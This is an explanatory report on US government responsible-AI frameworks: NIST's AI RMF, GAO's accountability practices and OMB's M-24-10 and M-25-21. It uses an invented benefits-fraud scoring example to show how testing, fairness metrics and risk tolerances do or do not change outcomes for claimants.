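# Responsible AI frameworks in government: what they require and whether they change outcomes

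## What responsible AI frameworks are and how they are meant to work

A responsible AI framework is a document that states principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and the steps an organisation takes to carry them out. The principles are broad, usually some version of transparency, fairness and accountability. The steps are more routine: putting a named person in charge of each system, writing down what the system is for, testing it before use, and continuing to check it afterwards. Companies write frameworks for themselves, and governments write them for their own agencies and sometimes for anyone else who wants to use them.

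Knowing whether these documents do any good is somewhat urgent in government, because people who dislike a company's AI can often go elsewhere but can't choose another benefits office. Government use of AI is also growing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reported 40 uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), testimony given to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

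The best-known framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published in January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That takes in a chatbot, and equally a modest statistical model that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. (Some US agency pages now say "SI" where older ones say "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the change to an executive order of September 2026 that told agencies to replace the term with "superintelligence".)

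### Values, standards and laws

A responsible AI framework adds specific actions to a statement of what an organisation values. A statement such as "Our AI will treat everyone fairly" includes no actions, so it is hard to tell when someone has failed to follow it.

A court or regulator can penalise whoever breaks a law, but the AI RMF is voluntary, so an organisation breaks no rule by ignoring it. However, a government can order its own agencies to follow steps from a framework. Those steps then bind officials but remain optional for everyone else.

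Frameworks are harder to distinguish from technical standards, since many standards are voluntary too. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes the international definition of a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Many standards are specific enough for an outside assessor to check a product or an organisation against them. The AI RMF is less specific. NIST (2023) wrote that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and that organisations may select from its categories according to their resources and capabilities. Two agencies could therefore both truthfully say that they follow the AI RMF while having few practices in common, which makes it hard to know what following it achieves.

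### Three principles in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses software to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and caseworkers then investigate the people it flags.

Transparency means that people can find out that a system is in use, what it does and how it affects decisions about them. The benefits office, for example, would write to a claimant under investigation to tell her that software had flagged her claim and which records it had used. According to NIST, people often need this information before they can challenge a wrong result.

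Fairness means, roughly, that the system does not treat some groups worse than others without good reason. To check this, the office might compare how often the software flags honest claimants in each group. If it flags 20 of every 1,000 honest claimants born in the country and 60 of every 1,000 born abroad, the false positive rates are 2% and 6%, and honest claimants born abroad are three times as likely to be investigated needlessly. Other measures of fairness can give conflicting results. A system can also be unfair when its predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups. NIST gives the example of such a system that people with disabilities cannot use.

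Accountability means an identifiable person or body answers for the system and must correct its mistakes. Here, the office could name an official with the power to suspend the software, and it could be required to restore any payment it stopped in error.

The three principles support one another, but meeting one does not guarantee the others. An office could publish everything about its software, including its false positive rates, and keep investigating the wrong people. NIST also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, though an opaque one is harder to check for accuracy or fairness.

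### Where the main frameworks came from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They were an early agreement among governments on what trustworthy AI should look like, including fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. They are closer to a statement of values than a set of working instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's.

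The GAO approached the subject as an auditor, so it needed something it could check. It held a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations, and published an accountability framework in June 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Harris counts nine key practices for governance, eight for data, nine for performance and five for monitoring, 31 in all. Some are quite concrete, such as that managers should define clear goals for a system, document where its data came from, and assess its performance against defined metrics.

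NIST's framework followed on January 26, 2023. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had required the agency to write it. NIST spent 18 months on the work and received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. The framework is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its first part describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and its second divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage).

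### The chain from framework to outcome

Any framework rests on a theory of change, which is a stated chain from inputs and activities through outputs to outcomes. Someone could test each link in that chain. Evaluators use the same terms for job training schemes, vaccination drives and AI. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary for federal agencies, defines outputs as the products or services that a programme delivers and outcomes as its desired results. For AI frameworks, an output is something an organisation produces by following the framework, such as a policy, a test report or an impact assessment (a documented review of a system's purpose, data, expected benefits and possible harms). An outcome is what happens to people or services, good or bad, whether or not anyone wanted it. One example is the share of claimants whom an office wrongly investigates.

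"Output" and "outcome" are both ambiguous in this field. Engineers call a model's predictions its outputs. NIST uses "outcomes" for many of the things the AI RMF is meant to put in place inside an organisation, so an agency can achieve an "outcome" in NIST's sense by adopting a policy, which an evaluator would call an output.

For the benefits office the chain runs like this:

1. The office adopts the framework. Its director signs a policy to that effect.
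2. The office assigns staff and sets up processes. Somebody has the job of reviewing the fraud software, and time to do it.
3. Those staff produce outputs. They write an impact assessment, and they run a test that turns up the false positive rates of 2% and 6%.
4. Managers decide something about the system that they would not otherwise have decided. They might raise the score at which a claim goes to investigation, remove a variable that stands in for country of birth, or stop using the software.
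5. Outcomes for people alter. The office investigates fewer honest claimants, ideally without missing more fraud.

NIST similarly expects risk management under its framework to prompt the people who design and deploy AI to think more critically about context and possible impacts. This should improve practice, make systems more trustworthy and eventually earn public trust. On the day it released the framework, NIST also said that following the process can maximise the benefits of AI while reducing the likelihood of harm to individuals and communities. An agency that abandoned all its AI would meet only one of these two goals, because it would lose the benefits along with the harm.

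The chain can break at any link. The reviewer may not have time for the review. The test may use old data from a different region. The report may arrive after the office has signed a five-year contract. Managers may raise the threshold, but caseworkers may then make up the shortfall in cases by investigating people the software did not flag. An auditor who finds an impact assessment on file therefore learns that the office reached the third link, but learns little about the remaining two.

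As an illustration with invented numbers, an office that has adopted the framework might have an 80% chance of completing each of the four further steps, given that it completed the one before. The chance that adoption changes outcomes would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Finding the assessment on file confirms two of the steps and raises the chance to 64%. But the later steps are probably harder, since writing a document is easier than changing a system that the office has already paid for. If the last two steps each have a 30% chance, then even with the assessment on file, the chance of any effect on claimants is 9%.

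An auditor can learn more from missing documents than from existing ones. If nobody assessed or tested the system, the framework can hardly have improved it through assessment or testing. Checks on outputs are therefore useful for finding agencies where a framework is not working, but they are weak evidence that it works anywhere.

### What would have happened anyway

At the far end of the chain, it is hard to tell whether the framework caused a change in outcomes. Suppose the office wrongly investigated 8% of honest claimants in the year before it adopted the framework and 5% two years later. That is a real improvement for claimants, but the supplier may have shipped a better model in the meantime, or press criticism may have pushed the minister to act.

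The evaluator has to estimate what would have happened in the same office over the same two years without the framework. This counterfactual can't be observed, so she often estimates it from a similar office that did not adopt the framework. If the error rate there fell from 8% to 6%, the framework appears to account for about one point of the adopting office's three-point improvement. If the rate there rose to 9%, the framework may have reduced errors by four points. The estimate depends on how similar the two offices are, which is always open to doubt when a framework is voluntary, because the offices that adopt it may already have been more careful.

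The GAO glossary distinguishes process evaluations from impact evaluations. A process evaluation assesses whether the essential elements of a programme are in place and conform to requirements. An impact evaluation estimates the programme's effect on outcomes by comparing them with what would have happened without it. An agency could meet every requirement in a process evaluation and still not learn from it whether the programme changed outcomes.

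### NIST's commitment to evaluate the AI RMF

NIST addressed the framework's effectiveness in a short section, *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023). It wrote that evaluations "will be part of future NIST activities" and would include ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST also encouraged users to evaluate periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage AI risks.

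The same section lists nine benefits that users can expect: better processes for governing and managing risk and for documenting outcomes; more awareness of trade-offs; explicit procedures for deciding whether to launch a system; established accountability policies; a culture that gives priority to risks and impacts; better sharing of information; more knowledge of the context in which a system operates; stronger engagement with interested parties; and more capacity for testing. Nearly all belong to the second and third links of the chain. The launch procedures NIST lists come closest to the fourth, but an organization could follow them and still make the same decisions as before. None of the nine benefits is a change in what happens to the people a system affects.

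A general framework can reasonably leave outcomes to its users, because a document for every sector cannot name the outcomes that matter in each. The right measure for a benefits office would be meaningless for a carmaker. But someone then has to check what happened where the framework was used.

In a roadmap that accompanied the framework, NIST proposed working with specialists in programme evaluation and organisations using the AI RMF to establish methods for capturing and sharing what they learned. The findings would inform revisions. The roadmap also includes case studies of single organisations or sectors, with information on resources, timeframes and effectiveness. NIST said its involvement would depend partly on the resources available.

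Nearly four years after publishing the AI RMF, NIST does not appear to have released an evaluation of whether it works. The framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a playbook of suggested actions released the same day and later material, including a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure, but no study of effects. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for evaluation. NIST's Metrology Center also publishes a catalogue of metrics for testing AI systems, sorted by the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthiness. An agency could use either to assess its AI systems without finding out whether the framework had improved them. Lane's January 2026 report for NIST is probably the closest to such an evaluation,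 but it proposes a way to evaluate AI standards and does not evaluate the AI RMF.

NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's notice about the revision cites that instruction but cites no findings on which parts of the first version worked.

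## What the NIST framework asks an organisation to do

NIST is still revising the AI RMF, so organisations that follow it use the January 2023 version. The practical part of that version, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes something a well-run organisation would have in place, such as an inventory of its AI systems. About half of the subcategories involve documenting something, and none sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet.

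Most subcategories do not specify who should do the work. An appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) partly addresses this by matching tasks to jobs. Senior leaders and boards handle governance, for example, while system operators and auditors handle monitoring. NIST also recommends separating the people who build or use a model from the people who verify it.

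### An invented score for benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores each claim, and caseworkers investigate every claim that scores above a threshold. This example is invented, and its numbers differ from those for the earlier benefits office. The agency receives 8,000 claims from group A and 2,000 from group B. In both groups, 5% of claims are improper, and the software flags 60% of those. But it also wrongly flags 5% of proper claims in group A and 10% in group B.

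| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Improper claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest claims | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Improper claims flagged | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Honest claims flagged | 380 | 190 | 570 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 39% | 24% | 34% |

Most of the people under investigation are honest, even in group A, where the false positive rate looks low. There are 19 honest claimants for every improper one, so the 5% of honest claimants who are flagged (380 people) outnumber the 60% of improper claimants who are flagged (240 people). The score is still much better than picking claims at random, which would find an improper claim only 5% of the time.

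### Govern

The govern function covers the rules and people that an organisation needs before it examines any particular system. The organisation should have mechanisms to inventory its AI systems (Govern 1.6). It should also document roles and lines of communication and make them clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation (Govern 2.1). Executive leadership should take "responsibility for decisions about risks" from developing and deploying AI (Govern 2.3).

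At the benefits agency, the director would sign an AI policy and name an official responsible for the claims score. The IT department would add the score to the agency's AI inventory, and someone would train the caseworkers. These steps would also produce a list of responsibilities and training records.

Purchasing staff are also involved, because the agency bought the software from a supplier. Govern 6 covers software and data from outside the organisation, including what to do when they fail. The agency might plan to go back to selecting cases by hand if the score fails. It might also use the contract to require the supplier to hand over its test results because, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and its measures may not match those of the organisation using the system.

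### Map

Mapping means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The organisation should determine and document its risk tolerances (Map 1.5), examine the potential costs of errors, "including non-monetary costs" (Map 3.2), and define, assess and document its processes for human oversight (Map 3.5).

Programme managers would probably lead this work at the benefits agency, with help from caseworkers, lawyers and, ideally, people who claim benefits. They would record that a wrong flag can delay a payment for weeks, and that the claimant may then be unable to pay the rent. Under Map 5.1, they would also estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, using sources such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. Most governments would call the main result an impact assessment.

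The managers also have to write down a risk tolerance. For example, they could decide that the false positive rates of the two groups may differ by at most a set number of percentage points.

For human oversight, the agency could require a caseworker to read the whole file before stopping a payment. It is unclear how much this would help. NIST wrote in 2023 that researchers needed to study how far people feel able, and have reason, to challenge an AI system's output. It also said that AI can amplify its user's biases in some tasks. Describing an oversight process is much easier than finding out whether caseworkers ever overrule the score.

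Once mapping is done, NIST expects the organisation to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The agency might stop there if it found, say, that a simple check against payroll records would catch most improper claims without any AI.

### Measure

The measure function consists mostly of testing, both before a system goes into use and regularly afterwards. Under Measure 2.3, the organisation measures performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Under Measure 2.11, it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Measure 3.3 calls for ways for "end users and impacted communities to report problems and appeal system outcomes". Measure 1.3 calls for the involvement of independent assessors, or of internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

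Analysts at the benefits agency would need claims whose true status they know, but if caseworkers investigate only flagged claims, nobody learns how many of the others were improper. NIST lists this lack of "ground truth" among the risks that are new or greater with AI. The agency could address it by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims.

The analysts then have to choose what to calculate, and the choice matters a great deal:

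- Overall accuracy is 92.3%, which sounds good, but software that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate.
- The false negative rate (the share of improper claims that the score misses) is 40% in both groups, so on this measure the groups fare equally.
- The share of all claimants flagged is 7.75% in group A and 12.5% in group B.
- The false positive rate is 5% in group A and 10% in group B.

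An analyst who reported only accuracy and false negative rates would have evaluated fairness, documented the results and missed the problem.

NIST gives more specific advice in the Playbook, an online companion that, like the framework, is voluntary. For each subcategory, it offers background, suggested actions, questions that an organisation can answer in its documentation, and further reading. The entry on fairness in the Playbook's *Measure* section suggests evaluating both false positive and false negative rates, and looking for data that stand in for group membership, such as ZIP codes.

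An agency that followed this advice group by group would find the gap between 5% and 10%. The Playbook then suggests defining "acceptable levels of difference in performance" and deciding what to do if the difference exceeds them. NIST does not set these levels, and the organisation is supposed to derive them from its own policies, business requirements, the law and ethical standards.

The organisation records the data, metrics and results in a test report. Under Measure 1.1, it also documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure.

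### The seven characteristics and their trade-offs

Accuracy and fairness are only part of what NIST wants organisations to evaluate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

1. Valid and reliable. The score does the job the agency bought it for, and keeps doing it. NIST treats this as a necessary condition of trustworthiness.
2. Safe. The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
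3. Secure and resilient. It can withstand attacks and unexpected changes, including attempts to tamper with its training data.
4. Accountable and transparent. People can get information about the system and its results, and somebody answers for them.
5. Explainable and interpretable. Caseworkers can learn how the software produces a score and what a high score means for a claim.
6. Privacy-enhanced. The agency limits what it collects and reveals about claimants.
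7. Fair, with harmful bias managed. The agency looks for bias in the data, in the software and in the judgement of its own staff.

NIST acknowledges that these characteristics can conflict. In its examples, interpretability can conflict with privacy or with predictive accuracy, and privacy can conflict with accuracy when data are sparse.

All three could come up at the benefits agency. A full explanation of a flag might reveal information about other people in the claimant's household. A simple points system is easy to explain but may catch fewer improper claims than a complicated model. Deleting or blurring records to protect privacy would probably reduce accuracy most for group B, because it has only 100 improper claims. Protecting privacy can also make fairness harder to check, because the agency can't calculate separate false positive rates if it refuses to record who belongs to which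 group.

According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the decision about what to do depends on values. NIST asks only that organisations make that decision transparently and be able to justify it.

### Manage

In the manage function, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has found. It determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed" (Manage 1.1). It assigns responsibility for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that do not perform as intended (Manage 2.4). It also tells the people concerned, "including affected communities", about errors and incidents (Manage 4.3).

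Managers can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. Under Manage 1.4, they should document the residual risk, which is whatever remains. NIST's *Manage*, another part of the Playbook, suggests they also document how they arrived at their risk tolerance.

Suppose each investigation costs the benefits agency $500 and each improper claim it finds saves $2,000. The 870 investigations cost $435,000 and save $600,000, for a gain of $165,000. But all of that gain comes from group A. In group B, the agency spends $125,000 to save $120,000 and wrongly investigates 190 people.

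Two hypothetical agencies have the same software and the same mix of claimants. In both, the groups' false positive rates differ by five percentage points. The northern agency tolerates a difference of up to six points, so it deploys the score. It records the needless investigations as an accepted residual risk, opens an appeals line, and schedules another test for the following year. The southern agency tolerates a difference of only two points, so it decides not to deploy the score and records why.

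Both agencies have followed the AI RMF, because each measured the risk, documented it and made a decision. Measure 2.6, on safety, comes closest to setting a limit, because an organisation following it must show that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organisation chooses that tolerance, since NIST says the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

Claimants in the south may not be better off. Caseworkers there will presumably keep choosing cases by hand, and they might investigate 12% of honest claimants in group B. This is why the Playbook suggests comparing an AI system's performance with that of people. NIST acknowledges that such comparisons are hard to make systematically, because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

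### Profiles

An organisation can adapt the four functions to its own circumstances by writing a profile. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several kinds. A use-case profile applies the framework to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity many sectors share, such as large language models or the purchase of AI systems.

Organisations can also write a current profile, which describes how they manage risk now, and a target profile, which describes how they want to manage it. They use the differences between the two to write an action plan. The northern agency's current profile might record that it tests the score once a year, while its target profile calls for testing every three months. Its action plan might be to hire another analyst.

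NIST provides no template for profiles, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has written one. CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* asks whoever writes a profile to describe the system, its main capabilities and the conditions in which people will use it, and to define what successful risk management would look like.

A profile could make the AI RMF much more demanding. For example, a national ministry could write a single profile for all benefits agencies that includes a maximum false positive rate. The northern and southern agencies would then have to meet the same limit. The ministry would be setting that limit, though, and NIST does not require anyone to write such a profile.

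### Flexibility, and whether anyone can fail

NIST set out to make the AI RMF "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". This makes sense because a single limit on error rates would be too strict for some systems or too lax for others. A false positive rate of 10% might be acceptable in a hospital's cancer screening tool, where a false alarm leads to another scan and a missed tumour can be fatal. It would be much harder to accept in software that automatically stopped people's benefits.

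A limit also needs a good metric. NIST wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that organisations can oversimplify or game the measures they have. Suppose NIST had capped the difference between groups' false positive rates at two percentage points. The northern agency could have complied by raising the rate in group A from 5% to 8%, which would have added 228 needless investigations in that group without preventing any in group B.

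Local judgement also has some advantages. How many honest people a government should investigate to recover public money is partly a political question. An agency that reports to elected officials has a better claim to answer it than NIST, a measurement institute, and the agency also knows more about its claimants.

The main criticism of this flexibility is that an organisation can hardly fail to meet the framework. NIST lets users choose among the categories and subcategories, set their own tolerance where no outside rule applies, and carry out the functions in any order once they have a governance structure. The northern agency could therefore have chosen its tolerance of six points after measuring the five-point difference, and an outsider would find it hard to tell unless the documents were dated.

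Another problem is that the organisation setting the tolerance may not be the one harmed. NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. That suits a company risking its own money, but at a benefits agency, managers set the tolerance and claimants bear most of the risk of being wrongly flagged. Measure 1.3 calls for consulting affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an agency that tolerates a lot of risk could presumably consult less.

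The criticism goes slightly too far, because an agency with no inventory, no tests and no responsible official could not honestly say that it follows the AI RMF. NIST also wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. But the agency itself decides whether the harm is severe, and the AI RMF does not provide for anyone to check that judgement.

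The AI RMF's flexibility seems right for a document that anyone in any sector can use, but without further rules the framework seems too weak to protect claimants. NIST more or less concedes this, writing that using the AI RMF alone will not provide appropriate incentives and that organisations should follow existing legal and sector rules on risk. Since April 2025, US federal agencies have also had binding requirements for high-impact AI, whether or not they use the AI RMF.

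### The GAO's auditable practices

The GAO's 31 practices are easier for an outsider to check. Harris describes four principles, each with two parts. Governance covers the organisation and the individual system; data covers what developers used to build a model and what the system runs on; performance covers the components and the whole system; and monitoring is meant to keep the system reliable and relevant over time. An auditor visiting the northern agency could ask for the catalogue of components, the technical specifications, the assessment of whether the data represent claimants, and the test results against defined metrics, and could report a missing catalogue as a failing. But the agency still defines the metrics, and none of the practices Harris describes limits how often a system may be wrong. The northern agency could probably pass with a false positive rate of 10% in group B if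 it had kept good records. The GAO's framework is therefore better for finding out whether an agency did the work, but no better for deciding whether the system is good enough to use. The two frameworks are compatible, and NIST's Playbook repeatedly recommends the GAO's as a resource.

### Where the revision stands

In July 2026 NIST's website listed a revised version of the AI RMF as in progress, and the same notice was still up in late August. No draft appears to have come out since. NIST (2026) did announce a draft report on attacks against AI systems on November 9, using "SI" in place of "AI" throughout the announcement. The framework has kept its old name so far, at least on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on September 30, 2026.

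It is uncertain how much the new version will differ. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction clearly affects Govern 3, which gives priority to "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". It probably affects Map 1.2, on the demographic diversity of the people who do the mapping, and may affect Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models. But none of the 72 subcategories contains the word "misinformation" or "climate", so NIST could read the instruction narrowly or broadly.

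For the benefits example, the most important question is whether NIST keeps Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias. The instruction, as NIST reports it, does not mention fairness or bias, so NIST could keep the measure. However, NIST's explanation of fairness refers to equity, and NIST might remove that reference if it reads the instruction broadly. If NIST dropped the fairness test entirely, an agency following the framework would have less reason to calculate false positive rates for each group. The agency might then report only the overall rate of 6%, which would not show that honest claimants in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to be investigated needlessly.

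The version number should indicate roughly how much has changed, because NIST said in 2023 that it would number minor revisions 1.1, 1.2 and so on, and change the first digit only for major ones. It also expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so the Playbook's advice to compare false positive rates remains for now.

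## How US agencies turned the principles into required practices

US federal agencies have binding rules for their riskier uses of AI, which developed largely separately from the AI RMF. The rules come from a presidential order, two acts of Congress and a series of memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management.

### From principles to a deadline

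President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. IRS (2026), the Internal Revenue Service's AI policy, reprints the order's nine principles. Most are broad; for example, AI should be lawful and accurate. A more practical principle is that agencies should test and monitor their AI, and be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications that do not work as intended. NIST used the same three verbs in the AI RMF two years later. The order also required agencies to compile an annual inventory of their AI uses.

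Congress wrote the inventory into law in December 2022, in the Advancing American AI Act, so agencies would still have to keep one if a president revoked the 2020 order. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) cites section 7225(a) of that Act. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had already told OMB to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI, but GAO found in December 2023 that OMB still had not issued it, which left agencies unable to plan how to comply.

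OMB released the guidance in March 2024, after President Biden had issued his own AI order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered two kinds of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, opportunities or access to critical services. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply nine practices to both kinds and six more to rights-impacting AI, or stop using any system that did not comply.

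### What changed in April 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and had OMB revise the memorandum. The replacement, issued on April 3, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. It puts much more weight on adopting AI quickly. But OMB kept most of the machinery, including chief AI officers, public inventories, impact assessments, waivers and the duty to stop using systems that do not comply. The main differences are in what agencies owe to the people affected:

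| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Number of minimum practices | 9, plus 6 for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026, with no provision for extensions |
| Testing for differences in performance between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
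| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the practices |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Who can decide that a system on OMB's list is not covered | The chief AI officer | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |

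The most serious loss is probably the test for differences between groups. The invented benefits agency's software wrongly flags honest claimants in group B twice as often as those in group A. It is also less accurate overall for group B (88.5%, against 93.3% for group A), so an agency following M-24-10 would very likely have noticed the problem. M-25-21 requires the agency to describe any data it holds on legally protected groups, document possible effects on civil rights, and watch for violations of civil rights law. A careful analyst would compare the groups while doing this, but the agency could probably complete the documents without the comparison.

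Dropping the notice requirement also weakens appeals, because a claimant may not know that software flagged her. OMB still requires human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and other laws may entitle her to reasons for the decision itself.

On the same day, OMB issued M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI. According to the IRS, agencies should state in a solicitation whether a planned use is likely to be high-impact. They should also require the vendor to provide enough information for an impact assessment and to notify the agency before adding new AI features.

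As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21. In December 2025, it added M-26-04, a memorandum that requires the large language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has also written AI-specific contract language that took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

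### How much of this comes from the AI RMF

Very little of the AI RMF has become required practice for agencies, at least formally. In M-24-10, OMB encouraged agencies to draw on it "as appropriate" for risks that the minimum practices did not cover. M-25-21 does not mention it.

NIST's AI RMF and OMB's M-25-21 overlap a good deal. Both call for realistic testing, an assessment of impacts, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that had followed the AI RMF carefully would have found M-25-21 fairly easy to comply with. But an agency can meet every OMB requirement without reading the AI RMF, so evidence about the federal practices is only indirect evidence about NIST's framework.

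### Which systems are high-impact

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
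- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, police risk assessments of individuals, benefit fraud detection, and decisions on federal hiring and pay. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

Some systems are not subject to this test. OMB does not count software as AI if it follows only rules that people wrote, however much harm those rules do. M-25-21 also excludes AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

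The high-impact category roughly combines the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories, but the definition no longer includes effects on the environment, and OMB's list no longer includes protecting elections or detecting cheating by students. A change in when OMB presumes that a listed use is covered may matter more. M-24-10's definitions already included the phrase "principal basis", but under that memorandum OMB presumed a listed use was covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes this only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A listed use in which AI strongly influences a decision without being a principal basis for it may therefore no longer be presumed covered. FedScoop noted that it is unclear how many of the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses also count as high-impact.

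"Principal basis" is also hard to apply. The benefits agency's score decides whom caseworkers investigate, and the caseworkers then decide whether to stop a payment. The score is plainly a principal basis for the decision to investigate. But the official classifying the software could look instead at the decision to stop the payment, and say that it rests on the caseworker's findings and that the score only prompted the investigation. The first reading seems to reflect the effect on claimants better, since an investigation can itself delay a payment for weeks.

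### The seven minimum practices

Agencies must do the following for each high-impact use:

1. **Test before deployment.** The tests should reflect the results expected in real use, and the agency must also plan how to reduce risks. If it has no access to the code or data, it can query the system and examine the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data.
2. **Complete an impact assessment.** This covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It also contains an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
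3. **Monitor the system in use.** Staff look for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or the setting in which people use it.
4. **Train the operators.** They need to know how to interpret this particular system's output and act on it.
5. **Provide human oversight.** When practicable, the system should also have a fail-safe that limits significant harm.
6. **Offer human review and appeals.** An agency may extend an appeals process it already has.
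7. **Take feedback from users and the public.** The agency must use it in decisions about the system.

The practices are binding, but none of them sets a limit on errors. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but lets them decide what that level is. The northern benefits agency, which tolerated a six-point difference between groups, could keep using its score under M-25-21 if it completed the seven steps.

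### Deadlines, exceptions and the people who grant them

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems followed all seven practices. If a system did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI part of it. OMB can check compliance through the annual inventory, periodic reviews or requests to the agency. OMB wrote that the memorandum does not create rights for the public, so a claimant probably could not sue an agency simply for skipping a practice.

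Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance. The officer maintains the inventory, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and can overrule a colleague's decision that a use is not high-impact. The officer must also promote AI adoption, which could make it awkward to hold up a popular project.

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer looks for problems in the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments before signing, but OMB does not give the reviewer a veto. OMB encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the programme's results accept the risk. That official knows the work best but may also want the system most.

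Agencies have two ways to use high-impact AI without following every practice. One is to run a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB does not say how long a pilot may last.

The other way is a waiver, which excuses a particular system from one or more practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find, from a written risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Cost or inconvenience alone should not be enough. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency also publishes a summary, as far as the law allows.

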